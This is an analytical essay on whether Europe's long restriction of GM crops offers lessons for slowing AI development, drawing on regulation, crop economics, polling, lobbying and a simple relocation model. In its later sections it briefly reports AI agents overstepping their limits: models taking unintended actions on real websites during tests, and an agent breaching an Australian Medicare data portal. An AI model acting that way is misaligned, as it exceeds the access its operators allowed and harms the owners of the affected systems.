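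Much of the work moved abroad. The same Commission study, as reported in Times Higher Education's *Lack of information and public scepticism on agricultural biotechnology*, found that large companies had relocated research and field trials outside the EU, while smaller ones had given up innovative plant biotechnology. In 2013 Monsanto announced that it would stop seeking approval to grow new GM crops in Europe. Public institutes submitted about half of European trial notifications in 2002 but only 15 per cent in 2007, when large companies submitted almost 80 per cent. Campaigners who objected to corporate control of seeds are unlikely to have wanted this shift. The Commission's reviewers offer several explanations for it, including the cost of complying with the rules and vandalism of trials.

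The 2018 ruling had a similar effect on gene editing. *The €3 Trillion Cost of Saying No*, a report by the Breakthrough Institute and the Alliance for Science, which both campaign for the technology, cites a survey in which more than a third of plant-breeding companies said they had stopped or reduced gene-editing research in response. Laboratory work continued, and teams in EU countries were developing 111 of the 744 gene-edited crop plants described in the scientific literature by July 2023, compared with 159 in the United States and 414 in China.

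### Planting and progress worldwide

It is hard to argue that Europe stopped GM crops from spreading, given recent planting figures. The world's GM area reached a record 216 million hectares in 2025 (AgriBusiness Global's *AgbioInvestor Updates GM Monitor with 2025 Global GM Crop Data*). The area shrank by 0.2 per cent in the United States, where farmers have few conventional fields of the main crops left to convert, but Brazil reached 70 million hectares and China's area grew by 79 per cent in a year. Developing countries now plant 57 per cent of the total (ISAAA's *Developing Nations Drive Global GM Crop Growth* (2026)).

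It is easier to argue that Europe helped keep the range of GM crops and traits narrow. Four crops (soybeans, maize, cotton and rapeseed) make up about 99 per cent of the area planted with GM crops, and nearly all of that area has one or both of the traits that companies were selling in 1996. Scientists have engineered plants to resist fungi, tolerate drought and heat, or use less nitrogen, but Noack and colleagues note that few of these have reached farmers. They blame consumer resistance to GM versions of staple foods and stricter regulation in many countries, which costs a developer more than $40 million for each new trait.

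Wheat shows how European caution could matter abroad. *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate* (Barbosa, Zurita and colleagues) notes that Roundup Ready wheat, which American campaigners opposed, never went on sale because of worries about export markets. Europe was one of those markets. The United States also told the WTO panel that Europe's moratorium had encouraged some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research (UNCTAD). The United States was arguing its own case, and nobody has measured how far other governments were following Europe rather than responding to their own voters. Still, acreage alone probably understates the worldwide effect. Argentina, Brazil, Paraguay and the United States have now approved a drought-tolerant GM wheat for planting, nearly thirty years after the first GM soybeans.

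### The reform of 2026

On 17 June 2026 the EU adopted Regulation 2026/1388, which loosens the rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), the EU's name for gene editing and similar methods. It came into force on 16 July, but according to the European Commission, edited plants remain under the old law until the new rules start to apply on 17 July 2028.

The regulation creates two categories. NGT1 plants have small changes that a conventional breeder might have produced. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) describes the limit as 20 base pairs, the paired letters of DNA, though developers may also insert longer stretches from plants that breeders could already cross with the crop. NGT1 plants need no GM authorisation, and only the seed needs a label. NGT2 plants have larger changes and face a lighter version of the old risk assessment. A plant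 edited to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify as NGT1, however small the edit. Europeans fought over those two traits in the 1990s. Crops with genes from unrelated species, including every GM crop that American farmers planted in 1996, stay under the 2001 directive.

Supporters of restraint can say that Europe resisted GM crops for a generation. The new rules will start to apply almost thirty years after the last approvals before the moratorium, and the original crops are still shut out.

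Verfassungsblog's article, subtitled "The Inevitability of Technological Change", takes the opposite view. It argues that the technology matured, decades of risk assessments found no new hazards, and the law eventually had to catch up. This is partly right, because the argument that Europe was falling behind plainly influenced the reform. But "inevitable" is too strong. Europe admitted a different technique, mostly for different traits, after a long political fight that could have gone the other way. The article itself expects the first products to take five to fifteen years, and doubts whether the limits leave enough room to attract investment. Many people who want to slow a technology would count a delay of that length as a success, but it wouldn't help anyone who wants to stop the technology permanently.

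Opponents are still fighting the reform. *Review 606*, a newsletter from the campaign group GMWatch, objects that most gene-edited plants will escape risk assessment, traceability and labelling. It quotes an Austrian seed-saving association's warning of "a wave of patents" and reports that groups are launching lawsuits in the EU. In Britain, the High Court ruled in June 2026 that the government had acted unlawfully in dropping compulsory labelling and traceability for similar plants. GMWatch concedes that the industry has been winning on new techniques, but notes that the industry has failed to roll back the restrictions on older GM crops.

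### What Europe gave up

The costs of the restrictions matter for judging whether Europe was wise to hold back GM crops, which is a separate question from whether it could. Europe did hold them back, and would have done so whether the crops turned out to be wonderful or useless. How hard this was depended on what companies and governments expected to gain at the time, and they expected enough to take the EU to the WTO.

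The benefits vary a good deal by crop. Hansen and Wingender, in a study described by Noack and colleagues, compared yields before and after adoption, between countries with and without GM crops, and between crops. They found large gains for cotton and maize and none for soybeans or rapeseed. Barbosa and colleagues put the average gain at about 25 per cent for insect-resistant cotton and 10 per cent for insect-resistant maize. Europe grows little cotton, and many of its maize fields have no serious corn borer problem, so it probably lost less than these averages suggest. It also gained from other countries' planting, because its livestock farmers buy feed on the world market and GM crops lowered crop prices by 10 to 20 per cent, according to one estimate.

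The record on pesticides is mixed. Insect-resistant crops have generally reduced insecticide spraying, and in India GM cotton prevented millions of poisonings a year among small farmers. Herbicide-tolerant crops have not reduced pesticide use overall and have greatly increased the use of glyphosate. In Brazil, Dias and colleagues linked glyphosate in rivers downstream of GM soybean farms to higher infant mortality. In the United States, the toxicity of the pesticides farmers used first fell and then rose, partly because weeds became resistant. The weedkiller was therefore a better reason for Europeans to oppose Roundup Ready soybeans than the fear of eating them.

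Noack and colleagues report that researchers now broadly consider the direct harm to human health from eating GM crops negligible. They also report that contact with the plants appears to pose little or no risk to the other species tested.

The largest estimate of forgone benefits comes from the Breakthrough Institute and the Alliance for Science, who say that rejecting new genomic techniques costs the EU €171–335 billion a year. They start from worldwide projections by the consulting firm McKinsey and assign about a sixth of each to the EU. Nearly half of the lower figure and more than half of the higher one is for human health, mainly preventing and treating disease, which the crop rules do not govern. Farming and food account for €72–123 billion, mostly for microbes and alternative proteins. The part labelled genetic engineering is €19–51 billion, and it covers future gene-edited products,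 so it is weak evidence of what Europe lost by refusing the crops of the 1990s. A better objection to the restrictions is that nobody can estimate the value of the useful plants that companies and public institutes never developed.

Defenders of the restrictions have three main replies. The first is that the risks are still uncertain. Teosinte, a wild relative of maize, appeared in Spain in 2014, and researchers have since shown experimentally that it can cross with MON810 and produce offspring that make the insecticide. *Transgenic maize cultivation in Spain*, by the campaign group Testbiotech, argues that the authorities underestimated such risks. Anses, the French food safety agency, wants MON810's maker to monitor for these hybrids, but the company has refused, arguing that teosinte is a general farming problem. The possibility of hybrids is a good reason for monitoring, but a weak one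 for keeping GM maize out of countries where teosinte doesn't grow.

Corporate control is a more serious concern. Four companies controlled over half the world's seed market in 2020, and they hold intellectual property rights over 95 per cent of maize and cotton varieties. Expensive regulation contributes to this concentration, because few public institutes or small firms can afford it. The restrictions limited what the big companies could sell in Europe, but also made it harder for others to compete with them.

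The argument from consumer choice depends least on the science. People may reasonably want to avoid a food for ethical reasons even if it is safe. When researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury on gene editing in 2024, labelling divided the jurors more than any other issue, but they eventually agreed that ingredient lists should name gene-edited products separately from GMOs. Labels can protect consumer choice without a ban on planting if farmers can keep GM and non-GM crops apart. Spanish growers have tried to do this for more than twenty-five years under voluntary guidelines, with no national law. The new regulation removes the label from food made with NGT1 plants, so the consumer-choice argument is stronger against the reform than it was for the original restrictions.

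## Whether AI resembles GM crops where it matters

Europe restricted GM crops under conditions that helped the opposition. Shoppers gained little from the crops, supermarkets could replace them, and a few governments could hold up approvals for all the others. Premise 4 of the argument requires AI to resemble GM crops in the respects that matter. It does in some but not in others, and a few of the differences make restraint easier.

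### What people would give up

AI users would have more to lose than European shoppers did in 1999, who lost nothing noticeable when a supermarket dropped GM soya. More than a billion people use AI. *Americans and AI 2026*, a Pew survey by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), found that about half of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from a third in 2024, and about a quarter used them daily. Thirty per cent of adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5 per cent said they hurt it.

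But wider use has not made people fonder of AI. In the same survey, 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society over the next twenty years and 16 per cent expected it to be good. Adults under 30 were the most pessimistic, although younger adults use chatbots more than older ones. In Britain, King's College London (2026) found that 42 per cent of adults deliberately limit their use of AI, and that 70 per cent think it would be difficult or impossible to avoid. Europeans similarly complained that unlabelled GM soybeans were hard to avoid.

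A pause also need not take away anything that people already have. Harrison pointed out in 2023 that limits on training future models would leave the current ones running. This argument works well for users but less well for the wider economy, because investors are already paying for the next generation. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) calls AI an engine of American growth and reports that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion. An American government that halted AI training would put existing investments at risk, whereas European governments mainly gave up future gains, because they froze GM crops before most of their farmers had planted any.

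### Money and lobbying

The $650 billion is about 280 times the world's GM seed sales in 1999. The comparison is crude, since one figure is planned investment and the other is revenue, but it gives an idea of how much more the AI companies have at stake.

Harrison thought in 2023 that the biotechnology lobby had been stronger than the AI lobby was. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. He doubted that AI companies were spending at that rate on AI policy, but expected this to change quickly. He cited a study that found corporate and citizen lobbying about equally successful in Europe, at around 60 per cent, whereas in the United States corporations succeeded 89 per cent of the time and citizen groups 40 per cent. If those figures are even roughly right, a citizen campaign to slow AI might fail in the United States even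 if it could succeed in Europe.

The AI industry is less united than the seed companies were, though. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. He opposes a general pause.

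David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called this plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Whatever Amodei's motives are, Sacks has a point about incentives, because expensive rules favoured the largest seed companies and could do the same for the largest AI companies. But a company can benefit from a rule that also slows it down, and GM campaigners never had the heads of the leading seed companies asking for such a rule.

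### Where a local ban can take hold

In 1999, five governments could keep a new GM crop out of every field in the EU, and national bans gave companies a reason to accept stricter common rules.

The EU's AI Act gives national governments no such veto. Companies can release a model without a vote of the member states, so a minority of states cannot block it. Instead, the Commission has had the power since August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Harrison thought in 2023 that member states could not set stricter rules of their own for frontier models, except perhaps under privacy law. Italy had used privacy law to ban ChatGPT that year, and downloads of software that disguises a user's location rose by 400 per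 cent.

American states have more freedom, and data centres give them something physical to refuse. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York ordered the first statewide moratorium on large data centres, stopping state permits for those using 50 megawatts or more (Washington Examiner, *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*, 2026). It lasts up to a year, while the state writes rules to protect the environment and electricity customers (Hochul's news release, quoted in King, *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY*, 2026). Other states would probably find voters receptive. YouGov (2026) found that 60 per cent of Americans, and 52 per cent of Republicans, would oppose a data centre in their own community.

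State bans on data centres probably could not start a regulatory ratchet like the European one. When Austria banned a GM maize, the seed company lost its Austrian customers, but if New York refuses a data centre, New Yorkers can still use AI that runs in Virginia. The company loses a building site but keeps its customers, so it has little reason to accept tougher national rules in exchange for permission to build in New York. This could change if enough states refused and sites became scarce. The federal government might also override the states, although in the spring of 2026, 31 per cent of the public supported a federal block on state AI laws, 40 per cent opposed it and 30 per cent were unsure (YouGov (2026)).

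### Whether rules can reach development

Europe's rules directly restricted the planting and sale of GM crops, and reduced research mostly as a side effect. Europe's refusal to approve some maize also affected American farmers, because shippers could not reliably keep it separate from other maize. An AI company, by contrast, can switch off a model in one country and go on selling it everywhere else, so one market's refusal puts much less pressure on development.

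However, AI development may be easier to control directly than GM crop development was. AI Impacts points out that training a leading model takes a lot of computing hardware, which is expensive and easy to track, and that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the supply chain. Better algorithms could reduce the hardware needed, but AI Impacts expects progress on them to slow sharply during a long pause, as money and talent leave the field. That seems right for a pause that covers the whole field, but a pause on only the largest training runs would give researchers a strong reason to work on efficiency.

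Rules on sale would not be enough for people who worry about losing control of AI. Europeans mostly feared harms from eating GM crops or growing them outdoors, so a ban on sale and planting dealt with most of the worry. But an AI system can cause trouble before anyone sells it. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites during the company's tests and internal work. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

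### Why location matters

Europe was a market that could refuse GM crops, which were developed largely in America. Companies build frontier AI mainly in the United States and China. A simple model with illustrative numbers helps show why this difference matters.

Suppose a region does a share *s* of the world's work on a technology and halts a fraction *f* of that work. Some of the halted work, a share *r*, moves elsewhere and continues. The world then loses *s* × *f* of the work and gets back *s* × *f* × *r*, so progress runs at

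1 − *s* × *f* × (1 − *r*)

of its former rate. Dividing 1 by this rate gives the time that the same progress now takes, relative to before. If the region halts everything (*f* = 1), the extra time is:

| Region's share of the work | Nothing moves (*r* = 0) | Half moves (*r* = 0.5) | Nine-tenths moves (*r* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* = 0.1 | 11% | 5% | 1% |
| *s* = 0.7 | 233% | 54% | 8% |

In the middle column, a one-year halt would set the technology back about 18 days if the region did a tenth of the work, and about four months if it did seven-tenths. The right-hand column shows that even a halt by a dominant region causes little delay if most of the work can move elsewhere.

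So a lot depends on *r*, and the evidence on it conflicts. Large companies moved GM research out of the EU when the rules tightened, while smaller ones tended to give it up. AI Impacts argues that relocation is usually limited, because centres of innovation are hard to build and seldom move to another country. It says American regulation of nuclear power seems to have held back research worldwide, since countries building new plants still use designs from before 1970. Russia and China approved COVID-19 vaccines sooner than Western countries did, but the vaccines were less effective. AI Impacts concedes that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research, and that anyone can transmit a finished system as software, but it adds that American law can often reach people and companies abroad.

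The model treats all work as interchangeable, which it isn't. It understates the effect of stopping the leaders if laboratories elsewhere mostly copy them, since everyone would slow down, and overstates it if rivals would respond by spending more.

Despite these faults, the model suggests that a European backlash against AI as fierce as the one against GM crops would do little to slow frontier AI development, while an equally fierce American backlash could slow it a great deal. Campaigners who take hope from the European case would therefore need to win in the United States, where GM campaigners mostly lost.

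### Rivalry between states

The United States went to the WTO over GM crops because its exporters were losing sales. European governments could accept that loss of trade without fearing for their security. AI is different, at least to the people who would have to approve a pause. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that President Trump has pushed back against a slowdown on the ground that China would gain an advantage. In the model, rivalry affects *f* before *r*, because a government that expects its rival to carry on may decide to halt nothing at all.

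Voters seem less worried about the race. About eight in ten Americans told the same pollsters that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, while slightly under half said so about competing with China. A government that had a lead and knew how large it was could also pause briefly without giving it up. But a long pause would probably require an agreement with China, whereas Austria could keep out GM maize without a treaty.

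### The 2023 findings, three years later

Harrison concluded in 2023 that the public was worried about AI but that protesters had no allies in power. We can now check that conclusion and examine the two questions he left open, about trigger events and pressure on companies.

The public is still worried about AI. The table gives the percentage of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

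| Year | All adults | Ages 18–29 |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 | 31 |
| 2022 | 38 | 29 |
| 2023 | 52 | 42 |
| 2024 | 51 | 39 |
| 2025 | 50 | 47 |
| 2026 | 52 | 55 |

Concern about AI jumped by 14 points between Pew's 2022 and 2023 surveys, which suggests that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, or something else at the same time, changed opinion, though Harrison doubted that ChatGPT had much effect. Since then concern has stayed level overall and kept rising only among the young. Worry about extinction has not grown in YouGov's polls either. In April 2026, 45 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end the human race, against 47 and 46 per cent in two polls from 2023. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73 per cent were concerned about a threat to human survival in September, but this was a different pollster asking a different question,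 so the 28-point difference does not mean that concern rose by that much in five months.

People also say they want AI to slow down. In late September 2026, 64 per cent of Americans thought it was developing too fast, including 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that in the summer of 2025, 67 per cent favoured a temporary pause on systems that outperform humans at most tasks until stronger regulations exist, and 16 per cent opposed it. Respondents were first told that some experts had proposed a pause, and the question mentioned no drawbacks, so the result probably overstates support. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

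GM campaigners succeeded without numbers this high across Europe as a whole. In 1999 only 24 per cent of people interviewed in the EU opposed GM food by Gaskell's measure, although opposition was much stronger in some countries, above all Greece. The survey questions differ too much for an exact comparison, but the AI campaigns clearly have no shortage of public worry. They are held back by the lack of a way to turn that worry into a decision, which the supermarkets and the blocking minority provided in Europe.

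Harrison argued that no equivalent of the supermarket campaign would stop AI development, because the companies were not building models for short-term profit, people used AI in too many ways to boycott it, and many models were free. All three reasons still seem sound. Employees might be a better source of pressure, since they are few and hard to replace. In 2018 some 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against a military AI contract called Project Maven, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Dropping one contract is a smaller step than stopping a research programme, but the example is a reason to pay attention to the letter of July 2026 even though that letter has no legal force.

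The claim that the campaigns have no allies in power is now partly out of date. Both houses of New York's legislature passed a data-centre moratorium in June 2026, by 44 votes to 16 and 102 to 39 (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). Data centres have also become an issue in major midterm races. But these politicians are mostly responding to complaints about electricity bills and natural resources, and they might be satisfied with cleaner data centres that pay for their own power, which would not satisfy people who want an AI pause. The GM coalition was also mixed, but nearly all its members wanted to keep the crops out.

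At the national level, the campaigns still have no equivalent of the Green ministers of 1999. The president opposes a slowdown, and neither party has a clear lead in public trust on the issue: 23 per cent of Americans trust the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent trust the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trust neither. A politician of either party could therefore take up the issue, but voters who want a slower pace have no obvious way to vote for it.

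Possible trigger events have already occurred. By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the government learned of it only in September. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The breach is fairly close to an example of a warning shot that Harrison had suggested three years earlier, an AI trying to hack a data centre. It also bears directly on the risk that campaigners warn about, unlike mad cow disease.

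There is little sign so far that the incidents have changed opinion. In late September, 64 per cent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 63 per cent in Pew's February survey, although Pew also let people answer that they were not sure. It is too early to rule out an effect, because the September poll came before Anthropic's disclosures in October and opinion on GM food took years to turn.

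### What has slowed AI development so far

Of these measures, only New York's moratorium legally restricts the building of AI infrastructure, and it probably has almost no effect on AI development. The state has almost no data centres (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*). Developers did want to build there, and the grid operator was reviewing 24 proposals totalling 9,000 megawatts, according to Gadget Review's *New York Bans New Data Centers For One Year*. But they can look for sites in other states, and delaying a permit by a year affects computing power that would not have come into use until some time later.

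Neither the employees' letter nor Amodei's plan has become law. The White House has secured only voluntary commitments, under which six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). These commitments do not require anyone to train models more slowly.

The agent incidents have had one definite effect on how a company develops AI. After its models misbehaved on real websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This may have made some testing slower or less realistic, but there is no evidence that it delayed a model. In November 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released a new model, and the three took the top places in the ranking that the independent tester Artificial Analysis published in *Google continues to accelerate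 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).
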